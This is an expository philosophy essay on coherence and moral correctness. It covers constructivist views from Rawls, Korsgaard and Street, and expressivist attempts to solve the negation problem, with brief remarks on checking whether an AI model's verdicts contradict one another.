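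Kauppinen and Hirvelä compare two people, Anna and Bella, who both believe that morality requires random killing. Anna has tested the belief against her other convictions and the best arguments she could find, while Bella has never examined it. They think that Anna has inquired responsibly, although her belief is no better justified than Bella's. They concede that reflective equilibrium can't guarantee understanding if understanding requires true beliefs. On that view, Anna can explain how her beliefs fit together, but her belief about random killing is false and so doesn't count as understanding.

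The method also prepares judges to justify their verdicts to other people, which is different from having a justified belief. Galileo had good grounds for believing that there were mountains on the moon but couldn't convince Cremonini, who refused to look through the telescope, and a cult leader may convince followers with bad arguments. Still, when a judge can explain a verdict, other people can dispute the reasoning. Someone who thinks the man wronged his brother can ask the judge why danger to the owner should excuse the reader, and whether the brother would have agreed.

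## Why constructivists tie correctness to coherence

A judge who works through the case of the brother's messages can reach either of two stable results, condemning the man or excusing him. A realist thinks at least one of these results is mistaken, however well it fits the judge's other beliefs. Some constructivists deny this because they think a moral judgment is correct when it fits the rest of the judge's standpoint in the right way.

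People who connect coherence with correctness may be making any of three claims:

- Coherence is evidence of correctness. Coherent judgments are more likely to be correct, but they could all be mistaken.
- Coherence is necessary for correctness. A judgment that doesn't fit the rest of the standpoint can't be correct.
- Coherence is sufficient for correctness. If a judgment fits, nothing else could make it mistaken.

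T. M. Scanlon accepts only the claim about evidence. He defends reflective equilibrium as the right method for working out what reasons people have, but in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014) he holds that truths about reasons don't depend on what anybody thinks. A philosopher can therefore use the method without holding that coherence makes moral judgments true.

The most direct way to make coherence sufficient is to adopt a coherence theory of truth, on which the truth of a proposition consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Coherence Theory of Truth*). W. V. Quine thought that ethics had to settle for such a theory because, unlike science, it can't check its claims against observation. Dorsey (2006), in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics*, develops the theory and argues that it wouldn't reduce moral inquiry to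 absurdity. People can't change their convictions at will, so they couldn't make any moral belief they liked true by changing their other beliefs to match, and until their convictions cohere they still have something to find out.

Whether a moral judgment counts as correct depends on which set of propositions the theory says it must cohere with. Bertrand Russell pointed out that even the false claim that a certain bishop died on the gallows coheres with some set of propositions. Ryan (2000), in *Coherentist Naturalism in Ethics*, chooses the largest and most coherent set of a society's moral values. On this view, a lone abolitionist in a slave-owning society could be right only if slavery clashed with most of what that society valued. If the society's values consistently supported slavery, the abolitionist would be mistaken by definition.

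### Rawls and the choice of principles

Rawls brought the word "constructivism" into ethics with his 1980 lectures, "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". He imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position" that represents them solely as free and equal moral persons. He wrote that "there are no moral facts" apart from this procedure, so the people in it are not trying to discover which principles are true.

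Rawls thought that choosing principles in the original position was like making fair bets on a coin. When people make fair bets, the result is fair whatever it is, and we have nothing else to check it against. Dividing a cake between two people is different, because we already know that equal slices are fair, and letting one person cut and the other choose is just a reliable way to get them.

David Brink reads Rawls's lectures on Kantian constructivism as a coherence theory, on which a moral claim is true if we would believe it in reflective equilibrium. Jezzi (2016) argues against this reading in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, because working through the choice of principles produces results we couldn't get just by making our beliefs about freedom and equality cohere. Reflective equilibrium matters later, when we compare Rawls's conception of justice with its rivals. Rawls also wrote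 that constructivism needs no special account of truth. He preferred to call first principles "reasonable" rather than true, but would call a particular judgment true if it followed from them.

If Jezzi is right, Rawls didn't think coherence was sufficient for correctness. On this reading, even a perfectly coherent defence of aristocracy would be mistaken if free and equal people wouldn't choose its principles. He did think a limited kind of coherence was necessary, since he required principles of justice to rank conflicting claims. Jezzi also notes that Rawls said he was describing constructivism, not defending it.

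Sharon Street calls views like this "restricted" constructivism, because they rely on some moral judgments to explain why others are correct. Rawls relies on the idea that people are free and equal. Scanlon, although a realist about reasons, is a restricted constructivist about wrongness. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which presupposes truths about what is reasonable. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout on Street's work, points out that the judgments a restricted constructivist relies on must themselves be correct. Otherwise the procedure could lead to conclusions that are coherent but wrong.

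### Korsgaard and reflective success

Christine Korsgaard tries to do without such assumptions in her 1992 Tanner Lecture, *The Sources of Normativity*. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and is tempted to suppress it. She would disapprove of herself for doing so. But she agrees with David Hume that people disapprove of injustice because it generally damages the system of justice, and she can see that suppressing this will in secret would do no such damage. So she decides to do what is useful and suppress it.

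Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop there. The lawyer's wish to do what is useful is only another inclination, so she can ask whether it gives her a reason, just as she asked whether her disapproval did. Korsgaard answers that "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success". A desire gives you a reason if, on reflection, you can endorse acting on it as a law for yourself.

What you can endorse depends on what Korsgaard calls your practical identity, the description under which you value yourself, such as parent, doctor or believer. You have an obligation not to do what this identity forbids.

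Korsgaard is interested in how the parts of a single decision fit together, as well as in whether verdicts agree. She borrows an example from Plato. I may keep my own weapon because I want it, but I may not refuse to return yours for that reason. I may, however, refuse because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the act and the purpose together, and the test is whether I could will that combination as a law.

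For Korsgaard, reflective success is necessary and sufficient for having a reason. She doesn't claim that obligations never conflict, so Sartre's student might still have two duties after reflecting. She also admits that her argument so far leaves an "element of relativism", because people who think of themselves only as stewards of their own interests could also be a law to themselves. She needs a further argument to show that everyone has moral obligations.

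### How Street derives reasons from values

Street doesn't think any such argument succeeds. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition from "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008). Roughly, something is a reason for you to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. Coherence with those judgments is again necessary and sufficient for correctness, and none of them has to be correct beforehand.

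Street explains "withstands scrutiny" with an example. A woman says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that the only way is by plane, and that she has no reason to board a plane. If she says this fully aware of what it means, Street thinks she doesn't really judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome. Similarly, someone who calls a man a bachelor while knowing he has a wife hasn't understood the word. Street thinks this follows from what valuing is, so she doesn't need a separate rule that people ought to be consistent. In "What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?" (2010), she describes her work as an analysis of what valuing involves and says it relies on no moral assumptions.

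If the woman doesn't know that only a plane will get her there in time, she can sincerely judge that she must go to Rome and that she has no reason to fly. But she is mistaken about flying, because her judgment that she must go, together with the facts, gives her a reason to fly. Street's view therefore allows people to be wrong about their reasons, even though only their own values set the standard.

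The same reasoning applies to the man who read his brother's messages. Suppose he judges that he has conclusive reason to keep his brother safe, and that the messages are the only way to find out where his brother is. He then has a reason to read them, even if the idea never occurs to him. If he could have found out by telephoning, reading them wasn't necessary, so his concern for his brother doesn't give him this kind of reason.

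Suppose he also judges that he has conclusive reason never to read other people's correspondence. According to Street, the deeper judgment settles what he has reason to do, and a judgment's depth depends on how strongly he holds it and how central it is among his other judgments. If he would give up almost anything for his brother and regards privacy as little more than good manners, he has conclusive reason to read the messages.

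*Applications in Metaethics* shows why Street needs a rule like this. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Without the rule, she would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. The rule implies that she should leave it, assuming she cares more about staying alive than about eating the chili.

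The handout's objection is that the rule is itself a substantive claim about reasons. Street replies that we are asking about Beth's reasons, and that Beth is, in an important sense, identified with her deepest values. But this assumes that a person's identity determines her reasons, which many people would deny.

The handout makes a similar objection to the Rome example. Suppose I judge that Beth has conclusive reason to get to Rome. It follows from my judgments that she has a reason to board a plane, but my judgments can't give her one. We therefore can't assume that whatever follows from a person's judgments is true. Street has to claim that it is true when people judge their own reasons, and she can't get that claim from the meaning of "valuing". This seems a good objection to the idea that her view assumes nothing, though the view might still be true.

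The man's reasons depend on his values, not the judge's, so a judge could be perfectly coherent and still be wrong about what the man had reason to do. Street's definition doesn't settle whose values determine whether the man's act was wrong. This is a version of the problem Schwartz and Velasco raised about whose standpoint counts.

### What contradictory verdicts show

Suppose the judge's own values settle whether the act was wrong, and the judge says "wrong" on Monday and "not wrong" on Tuesday. If the judge's values haven't changed, and the deeper ones support Tuesday's verdict, then Monday's verdict was a mistake. On Street's view, the judge can discover this just by examining their own values and the facts of the case.

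If the judge's values support both verdicts equally deeply, then on Street's view there may be no correct answer from the judge's standpoint, whereas a realist would say that there is an answer the judge doesn't know. On Street's view, a judge who gave either verdict would then be claiming more than their values support.

Constructivists can't avoid this result by saying that a judgment is correct if it follows logically from everything the judge accepts. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so any judgment made by someone with two contradictory beliefs would be correct. Street avoids this by giving priority to the deeper judgment. But as the handout points out, weighing judgments by depth is not a matter of what they entail. Sankaran (2014) argues in *Two Essays on Constructivism* that Street still needs a theory of what normative claims mean.

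A judge who knowingly affirms both verdicts is like the woman who must get to Rome but sees no reason to fly. On Street's account, at least one of the verdicts isn't really a judgment. This doesn't apply to a person who has forgotten Monday's verdict or an AI model that answers in separate runs, because neither has both verdicts in view. A tester could show the model both answers and ask whether it affirms both. If it does, and can't explain how the cases differ, a constructivist has some reason to doubt that it was making moral judgments at all.

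A judge can sometimes reach more than one coherent set of views, as in some of Freivogel's simulations. If coherence is only evidence of correctness, the judge doesn't know which set is right, whereas if coherence is enough to make views correct, each set would be correct for a judge who ended up with it.

### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, and none of his values conflict. By his own standards, he has no reason to be less cruel. The historical Caligula did have such reasons, since he presumably also wanted safety and admiration, and his own guards murdered him.

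Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, because our reasons depend on our values, not his. She also thinks we resist her conclusion partly because we picture a cruel human being, when somebody who cared only about making others suffer would be more alien than anyone we have met. That may explain some of our resistance, but many people will still think that even an alien has no reason to torture anyone.

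Kantians deny that Caligula is coherent. Korsgaard's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Caligula can't act on a desire unless he takes it to be a reason.
2. Whether he takes it to be a reason depends on how he thinks of himself, perhaps as a connoisseur of pain.
3. He could have thought of himself in some other way. But he needs some conception of himself in order to act, and he needs it because he is human and can reflect on his desires.
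4. His humanity is therefore the source of all his reasons, so he must value it if he takes any of them seriously. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, Korsgaard writes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".
5. Reasons are not private, so he must value other people's humanity too.

Step 4 is doubtful, because people don't have to value everything that makes their valuing possible. For example, people have to be alive to value anything, but they may not value being alive. Step 5 is harder to defend. Korsgaard imagines a victim asking a tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" She thinks the tormentor can't hear this as mere noise and has to acknowledge a reason to stop. But Caligula could reply that he would hate it, and that this is why he is doing it. He understands that his victim has a reason to want the pain to end, but it doesn't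 seem incoherent for him not to share that reason.

Realists use the example of torture against constructivism in general. Ronald Dworkin argued that only realism can support our conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. He thought this made realism more plausible even if realists couldn't answer Street's Darwinian dilemma.

This argument is less decisive than it looks, because Street's claim is about what Caligula has reason to do. She could agree that the torture is wrong by standards that we accept and he doesn't, but deny that they give him a reason to stop. The case refutes her only if people always have reason not to do what is wrong. Many realists believe this, and so does Korsgaard, but Philippa Foot denied it in a 1972 paper.

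Realism also has a strange implication. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone values, the right thing to do could in principle be something all of us would find repugnant, however long we reflected. Ryan thinks we wouldn't know how to interpret that claim. It is hard to say whether this implication is worse than admitting that Caligula has reason to torture people. Constructivists still have as much reason as anyone to keep Caligula from judging cases, because the rest of us would have good reason to reject his verdicts even though they would be perfectly coherent.

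### When coherent standpoints disagree

Less alien standpoints can also be coherent and disagree. Korsgaard's lectures discuss a knight who thinks he will be dishonoured unless he duels a man who insulted him. His identity depends on his reputation in a small social world. Most people today would think it wrong to try to kill someone over an insult.

Suppose a modern doctor, insulted in the same way, thinks she has no reason to fight. On Street's view, she and the knight may both be right, because each is judging their own reasons. If the doctor also says that the knight has no reason to fight, she may be mistaken, although she can still have good reason to take away his sword. Their conflict is then like the one between Williams's two officers, who give Smith opposing orders although neither believes anything false.

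Williams suggested that we can still evaluate the knight's values by asking whether the social world they belong to is a good place to live. For example, we might ask whether people who live by a code of honour are often miserable or die young. Korsgaard agrees that this limits relativism, since some ways of thinking about ourselves are healthier than others. But anyone who judges the knight's values this way assumes that flourishing matters more than honour. A knight who would rather die than be dishonoured could understand the evidence and still reject that assumption.

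### Why anyone should care about coherence

Korsgaard and Street both think that some coherence is built into acting or valuing, so that people who flout it completely aren't really doing either. David Enoch objected to this kind of argument in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Someone who makes no attempt to checkmate her opponent isn't playing chess, but that matters only if she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, people who learn that their incoherence disqualifies them as agents could say that they are happy to be "shmagents", who are much like agents but lack the aims that agency requires. To show that they are making a mistake, a constructivist would have to show that they have a reason to be agents, and agency itself can't supply that reason.

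Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that agency is unlike chess because nobody can stand outside it. People who ask why they should be agents are asking for reasons and weighing the answers, so they are already acting as agents. Enoch responds that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about winning it. Street can answer that if you set aside all your values and then ask why you should value anything, nothing could count as a right or wrong answer.

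Realists face a similar question. If they say that an independent moral fact gives us a reason, we can ask why we should act on it. Korsgaard complains that they eventually just insist that some things are reasons, and Enoch thinks they are right that some things are. But if realists can stop at that claim, it isn't obvious why constructivists can't stop at what valuing involves.

Even if constructivists can answer Enoch, the Rome example supports only a modest demand for coherence, because it involves just a few judgments that the woman has in mind at the same time. It doesn't show that she must remove every conflict among the hundreds of things she values, or that failing to do so would mean she values nothing. A judge can sincerely value privacy and never notice that this conflicts with a verdict given years ago. Constructivists need a further reason to say that such a judge ought to look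 for hidden conflicts. They may find one in the judge's own values, for instance if the judge cares about treating like cases alike.

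## How expressivists explain that two moral claims contradict each other

For a realist, the Monday and Tuesday verdicts on the brother's messages contradict each other because they can't both be true. Expressivists, who take the verdicts to express attitudes, need a different explanation. They can't just say that the judge's attitude changed, because someone who has a headache on Monday and none on Tuesday has also changed without contradicting anything.

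Most expressivists start from the way beliefs clash. Someone who believes that grass is green disagrees with someone who believes that it isn't, and a person who believed both would be making a mistake. If the disapproval that "wrong" expresses clashes in the same way with the attitude that "not wrong" expresses, expressivists can say that the two claims contradict each other because the attitudes clash. Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, call such attitudes "discordant". Expressivists have found it surprisingly hard to say which attitude "not wrong" expresses and why it is discordant with disapproval.

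### The Frege-Geach problem

In the 1960s Peter Geach and John Searle argued that expressivists couldn't explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences. Geach used this argument:

- Lying is wrong.
- If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
- So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Anyone who sincerely asserts the first premise disapproves of lying, but someone can assert the second without disapproving of it. In the same way, someone can say "if it rains, the match is off" without believing that it is raining. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean different things in the two premises, so the argument shouldn't be valid. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem because Gottlob Frege had made a similar argument about the word "not".

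R. M. Hare replied in 1970 that a word can keep the same meaning in sentences that express different things. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both. Hare's reply leaves expressivists with the large task of finding rules for working out which attitude a complex sentence expresses from the attitudes its parts express. The rules also have to explain why arguments like Geach's are valid.

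Schroeder (2008) argued in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* that no expressivist had explained why a moral sentence contradicts its own negation, which should be the easiest part of explaining how moral claims contradict each other.

### The missing place for "not"

Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 and 2001 why expressivists find it so hard to explain how two moral claims contradict each other. There are three places to put "not" in "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong", but only two in "Jon disapproves of stealing", which leaves no counterpart for "Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong".

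| What Jon thinks | Report of Jon's attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of stealing. |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of stealing. |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not stealing. |

If Jon merely doesn't think that stealing is wrong, he may never have considered the matter. If he thinks that stealing is not wrong, he thinks it is permissible. If he thinks that not stealing is wrong, he thinks people have a duty to steal. Anyone scoring a judge needs to distinguish these three attitudes. A judge who says "not wrong" about the brother's messages contradicts a judge who condemns the man, but a judge who has no view does not.

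Schroeder proves that disapproval of something else can't fill the gap. The proof relies on the idea of an inconsistency-transmitting attitude, which is an attitude that a person can't consistently hold towards inconsistent things. Belief and intention are like this. For example, it is a mistake to intend both to go to Paris tonight and not to go. Wondering doesn't transmit inconsistency, because a person can consistently wonder both whether it will rain and whether it won't.

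Suppose that disapproval is inconsistency-transmitting, and that "stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *x*:

1. "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing.
2. "Stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *x*.
3. "Not stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of not stealing.
4. "Not stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *y*.

Suppose "Stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *x*, and "Not stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of *y*. "Stealing is wrong" contradicts the first claim, so *x* must be incompatible with stealing. "Not stealing is wrong" contradicts the second, so *y* must be incompatible with not stealing. Anyone who does *x* is therefore not stealing, and anyone who does *y* is stealing, so nobody can do both. It follows that "Stealing is not wrong" and "Not stealing is not wrong" contradict each other too. But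 they are consistent, because together they say only that stealing and not stealing are both permissible, which is what people believe about most acts, such as going for a walk. "Stealing is not wrong" therefore can't express disapproval of anything.

### Tolerance as a second attitude

Expressivists can say that someone who thinks stealing is not wrong has a second attitude towards it, which Schroeder calls tolerance. On this proposal, it is inconsistent to disapprove of an act and tolerate it. Judging an act both wrong and not wrong is therefore inconsistent, as it should be, while someone can consistently tolerate both walking and not walking. Simon Blackburn used a similar pair of attitudes in 1988.

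Schroeder objects that this assumes what expressivists have to explain. Someone might believe that permissibility and impermissibility are separate properties, neither definable in terms of the other, and use "not permissible" to mean just "impermissible". If she adds that nothing can be both, we will want to know why, and she has ruled out the obvious answer, that to be impermissible is just not to be permissible. Expressivists who treat disapproval and tolerance as unrelated attitudes have the same problem.

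Schroeder distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. In the A-type, someone has the same attitude towards two inconsistent things, as when Jon believes that grass is green and also that it isn't. In the B-type, someone has two different attitudes towards the same thing, such as disapproval and tolerance of stealing. Schroeder thinks expressivists may assume A-type inconsistency, because belief and intention are familiar examples, but he thinks there are few good examples of the B-type.

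The problem grows with longer sentences. Thinking that murder is wrong and stealing is wrong differs from disapproving of the combination of murder and stealing. It also differs slightly from disapproving of each separately, since people don't always believe the conjunction of everything they believe. Expressivists therefore seem to need a new attitude for "Murder is wrong and stealing is wrong", another for its negation, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted this in 2006, giving each kind of complex sentence its own kind of attitude. Schroeder complains that they have listed what expressivists need to explain without explaining it.

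Gibbard's account is simpler. He imagines "hyperplanners", who have decided what to do in every possible situation. Thinking that stealing is wrong corresponds to the set of hyperplanners who agree, and thinking that it is not wrong corresponds to the set of all the others. Schroeder objects that this identifies the second state of mind only as whatever conflicts with the first. The account also has a technical flaw, because Gibbard's hyperplanners are never indifferent. Any who don't rule out stealing have therefore decided to steal, so "stealing is not wrong" becomes equivalent to "not stealing is wrong". James Dreier proposed letting hyperplanners be indifferent, which fixes this flaw but doesn't answer Schroeder's main objection.

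### Being for

Schroeder reaches his own solution by asking why "green" causes no such trouble. Believing that something is green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green, so "not" can go between them, as in "Jon thinks that grass is not green". If believing-green were instead a single, unanalysable attitude that Jon had towards grass, there would be no place for that "not".

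Expressivists can divide disapproval in the same way. Schroeder calls the general attitude "being for", a positive attitude towards doing something. People who are for doing something tend to do it, other things being equal. To disapprove of stealing is to be for blaming people for stealing.

| What Jon thinks | Schroeder's analysis |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for stealing. |
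| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong. | Jon is not for blaming for stealing. |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong. | Jon is for not blaming for stealing. |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for not stealing. |

The analysis now has enough places to insert "not". Judging stealing wrong is inconsistent with judging it not wrong because nobody can both blame and not blame people for stealing, so the apparent B-type inconsistency is actually A-type. Schroeder uses blaming only as an example and thinks avoiding would work as well, though of the two only blaming leaves room for moral dilemmas.

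The solution also explains Geach's argument. Let *a* be blaming for lying and *b* be blaming for getting your little brother to lie. Someone who accepts the first premise is for *a*. The second premise amounts to "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong", so someone who accepts it is for *not-a or b*. Someone who accepts both premises is for *a* and for *not-a or b*, and no one can satisfy both without doing *b*. A person who then denies the conclusion is for *not-b*, and so is for inconsistent things.

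This explanation works only if the attitude Schroeder calls "being for" is inconsistency-transmitting, meaning that it is inconsistent to hold the attitude toward inconsistent contents. Schroeder doesn't prove that it is, but thinks expressivists may hope so because intention has this feature. Some philosophers argue that intentions clash only because they involve beliefs. If these philosophers are right, expressivists lose their best example of an attitude other than belief that is inconsistency-transmitting.

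The main problem comes from sentences that mix moral and ordinary claims. "Stealing is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "stealing is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If the mixed sentence expresses a belief, we can't explain its clash with "stealing is not wrong" as A-type inconsistency. If it expresses being for, we can't explain its clash with "grass is not green" that way. Schroeder concludes that all sentences must express the same general attitude, so ordinary beliefs must also be cases of being for. In his book *Being For*, he suggests that to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green.

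This is a strange result for expressivists, many of whom started from the thought that beliefs can't motivate people and attitudes can. Schroeder isn't an expressivist and doesn't think the resulting theory is true.

It also creates a new problem, which Incurvati and Schlöder describe in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*. There are now too many places for "not", because proceeding as if grass is not green differs from not proceeding as if it is green. Schroeder deals with this by having each sentence express a pair of attitudes, one at least as strong as the other. He then suggests that a sentence with "might" expresses only the weaker one. But for moral sentences he has to make the two attitudes identical, so "stealing might be wrong" would mean the same as "stealing is wrong". His account would then wrongly treat a judge who has doubts as convinced.

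Sinclair (2011), in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation*, objects that being for blaming isn't part of being for not blaming, so Schroeder hasn't explained how "stealing is wrong" keeps its meaning inside "it is not the case that stealing is wrong". This objection seems too demanding. The belief that grass is green isn't part of the belief that grass is not green either, yet "grass is green" keeps its meaning when negated. Sinclair proposes instead that "not wrong" expresses the rejection of a policy. Someone who thinks murder is wrong has a policy of responding to it in a certain way, while someone who rejects that policy is committed to responding in some other way, and nobody can do both. The proposal sounds more natural than Schroeder's "being for", but it works for much the same reason, since "some way other than that" provides the missing place for "not".

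### Whether different attitudes can clash

Baker and Woods reply that B-type inconsistency is perfectly familiar. They use the term for any clash that doesn't come from having the same attitude towards inconsistent things, and give several examples:

- Someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't. Being 60% and 40% confident of the same two things would be fine, so the clash can't come from the things themselves.
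- Someone prefers pizza to curry, curry to soup, and soup to pizza.
- Someone intends to do each of two things while believing that nobody can do both.
- Someone likes and dislikes the same pair of shoes, all things considered.

Approval and disapproval seem to belong on this list. Someone who disapproves of both dancing and not dancing is merely mean-spirited, but someone who both approves and disapproves of dancing has discordant attitudes.

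Baker and Woods add that nobody has fully explained A-type inconsistency. Calling belief "inconsistency-transmitting" labels the fact that beliefs with inconsistent contents clash, but doesn't explain why they do when fears, for example, do not. The explanations philosophers have offered, such as that clashing attitudes can't serve their functions, apply equally to liking and disliking the same shoes.

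These examples defeat the claim that only A-type clashes are respectable, but they don't supply the endless series of attitudes that expressivists seem to need to explain complex sentences. Baker and Woods accept that an expressivist theory may have only a finite number of unexplained assumptions, and that the clashes between complex states must follow from those between simple ones. They think Gibbard's approach may meet this condition, because it builds complex states by simple operations on sets of hyperplanners. "And", for instance, picks out the hyperplanners who belong to both sets. But they admit that expressivists still need a complete set of rules.

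Their other proposal concerns logic. Attitudes can clash without contradicting each other. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds very odd, but both halves could be true. Mark van Roojen worried that expressivists would have to count it as a contradiction, since it expresses clashing attitudes. Schroeder concluded that expressivists must find a special kind of clash to explain logic.

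Baker and Woods think expressivists should look at the sentences instead. Realists already have to do something similar. "This is water" and "this is not H₂O" can't both be true, but they aren't logically inconsistent, because one has to know some chemistry to see the problem. "This is water" and "this is not water" are logically inconsistent, because one only has to understand "not". Likewise, two moral sentences are logically inconsistent if their logical words and structure alone guarantee that they express discordant attitudes. We can tell that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" clash without knowing which attitude "wrong" expresses, but we have to know what "believe" means to see a problem with the sentence about rain.

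They also need to explain how the sentence about rain could be true. If Frank says it, his friend Lou can reply "that's true" without conflict, because Lou is saying only that it is raining and that Frank doesn't believe it. Nobody could agree with "stealing is wrong and stealing is not wrong" without conflict.

This is a good answer to Marino's question of why only some conflicts of attitude are logical mistakes. It also suggests that a scorer can mark an AI model's verdicts as contradictory without deciding whether the model has any attitudes, since the contradiction is between the sentences. But it assumes that "not" always turns an attitude into one that clashes with it, and the missing rules would have to show how "not" does this.

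### Opposed and unopposed

In a 2009 paper Horgan and Timmons tried to find the missing "not" in ordinary English. "It is not the case that the soup is pleasant" is weaker than "the soup is unpleasant", because soup can be neither. Similarly, they say, if Jon has no view about stealing, he is not opposed to it, but he is not *unopposed* to it either. He is unopposed if he thinks that stealing is not wrong.

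*Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?* (Mabrito 2018) argues that this shows only that nobody can be opposed and unopposed to the same thing at once, which isn't enough for two people with those attitudes to disagree. Suppose paint fumes dispose Marie to get headaches and dispose Angela not to get them. No one can have both dispositions, and many people have neither, but Marie and Angela don't disagree about anything.

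Horgan and Timmons describe the attitudes in more detail. Someone opposed to stealing is disposed to refrain from taking children's candy because it is stealing, and someone unopposed is disposed *not* to refrain for that reason. Mabrito points out that these are still dispositions, and we have no explanation of why two people with these dispositions disagree when Marie and Angela do not.

Mabrito seems to be right, and this matters for the Monday and Tuesday verdicts because the judge need never have been opposed and unopposed at the same time. Without a further account of disagreement, the change of verdict is no more a contradiction than having a headache on Monday and none on Tuesday. The proposal also seems to make it impossible for anyone to hold both views at once, although people do sometimes hold contradictory views.

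### Hidden conditions

Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, blame the problem on words like "required" and "forbidden". They think that these words contain a hidden "all", much as loving tennis might mean liking everything about it. To think that George is required to give to charity is to approve of his giving *whatever he happens to want*. The hidden "all" provides the extra place for "not":

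| What Sally thinks | What Sally approves of |
|---|---|
| Giving is required. | George's giving, whatever he wants |
| Giving is not required. | George's not giving, given some of the desires he might have |
| Not giving is required. | George's not giving, whatever he wants |

On Schwartz and Hom's view, Sally needs only one attitude, approval, which she has towards the act itself. They think this gives them an advantage over Schroeder. If Sally is for praising people who give to charity, she has a motive to praise them, but thinking that giving is required should motivate her to give. Someone can have the first motive without the second, since many consequentialists think there is sometimes reason to praise an act that there is no reason to do. Schroeder would have to explain why someone motivated to praise giving is also motivated to give.

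That is a fair complaint about being for, but Schwartz and Hom's own account has trouble with heroism. Someone may approve of a soldier throwing herself on a grenade, regardless of what the soldier wants, without thinking that she is required to do it. Schwartz and Hom suggest that heroic acts may be required in some broad sense, which many people will find hard to accept. Their account also makes "required" and "forbidden" contradict each other, so a judge who thinks that one act is both would be making a logical mistake. Philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas wouldn't want a theory of the word "required" to decide whether that is a mistake.

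The account also relies on approval being inconsistency-transmitting, just as Schroeder's relies on the attitude of "being for" having that property. Schwartz and Hom acknowledge that it leaves the original Frege-Geach problem about "if" unsolved.

### Taking the clash as basic

In *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, Shiller thinks that expressivists needn't explain why the attitudes expressed by contradictory moral claims clash. On this view, the clash, or discordance, has a descriptive side and a normative side. The descriptive side is that people seldom hold discordant attitudes together, and when they do, they feel a tension that makes them reconsider. The normative side is that they shouldn't hold both.

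Shiller explains the descriptive side by how the states are defined. A state counts as tolerance partly because it tends to drive out disapproval of the same thing, just as a state counts as an intention partly because of how it interacts with beliefs and desires. Psychologists then have to find out how the brain produces such states. Producing endlessly many of them may be no harder than producing endlessly many beliefs, and evolution could have adapted the same machinery for both.

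On the normative side, Shiller proposes a basic norm against both tolerating and disapproving of the same act. Complex sentences could require infinitely many such norms. Shiller replies that expressivism is a theory about psychology, and that an untidy set of norms is no evidence against a psychological theory, just as our conviction that it is wrong to torture dogs is no evidence that dogs are conscious.

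As Shiller acknowledges, only expressivists about all norms, including norms of rationality, can give this reply. For them it is consistent, and better than it first sounds, because every theory has to leave something unexplained. But Shiller does not explain how the clash between "wrong" and "not wrong" differs from the one in "it is raining but I don't believe it". Expressivists who like the proposal could borrow that explanation from Baker and Woods.

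### Assent and dissent

Incurvati and Schlöder think that examples of B-type inconsistency leave three things to explain: how "not" can work the same way in "stealing is not legal" and "stealing is not wrong", how we can recognise a contradiction by understanding "not" alone, and where all the attitudes expressivists need come from.

Some expressivists start with assent and dissent, the attitudes people express by answering "yes" or "no" to a question. Assenting to something and also dissenting from it is inconsistent, and these expressivists take this B-type clash, between two different attitudes to the same thing, as basic. They then explain what words mean by the inferences people may draw from them. For example, someone who assents to "stealing is not legal" is committed to dissenting from "stealing is legal". Someone who assents to "stealing is wrong" is committed to disapproving of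 stealing, and vice versa.

Expressivists then don't need a special attitude of tolerance to explain "stealing is not wrong". Anyone who assents to that sentence is committed to dissenting from "stealing is wrong", and so disagrees with anyone who assents to the latter. The word "not" has the same function here as in the sentence about the law.

Dissent can also be tentative. Suppose Alice says that X or Y will win an election, and Bob answers, "No, X or Y or Z will win." Bob dissents from what Alice said, but he isn't claiming that X and Y will both lose. If Z drops out, he can agree with Alice without changing his mind. A judge who says an act "might not be wrong" dissents tentatively, while one who says it "is not wrong" would have to change their mind to agree that it is wrong. Incurvati and Schlöder can therefore distinguish "might be wrong" from "is wrong", which Schroeder can't.

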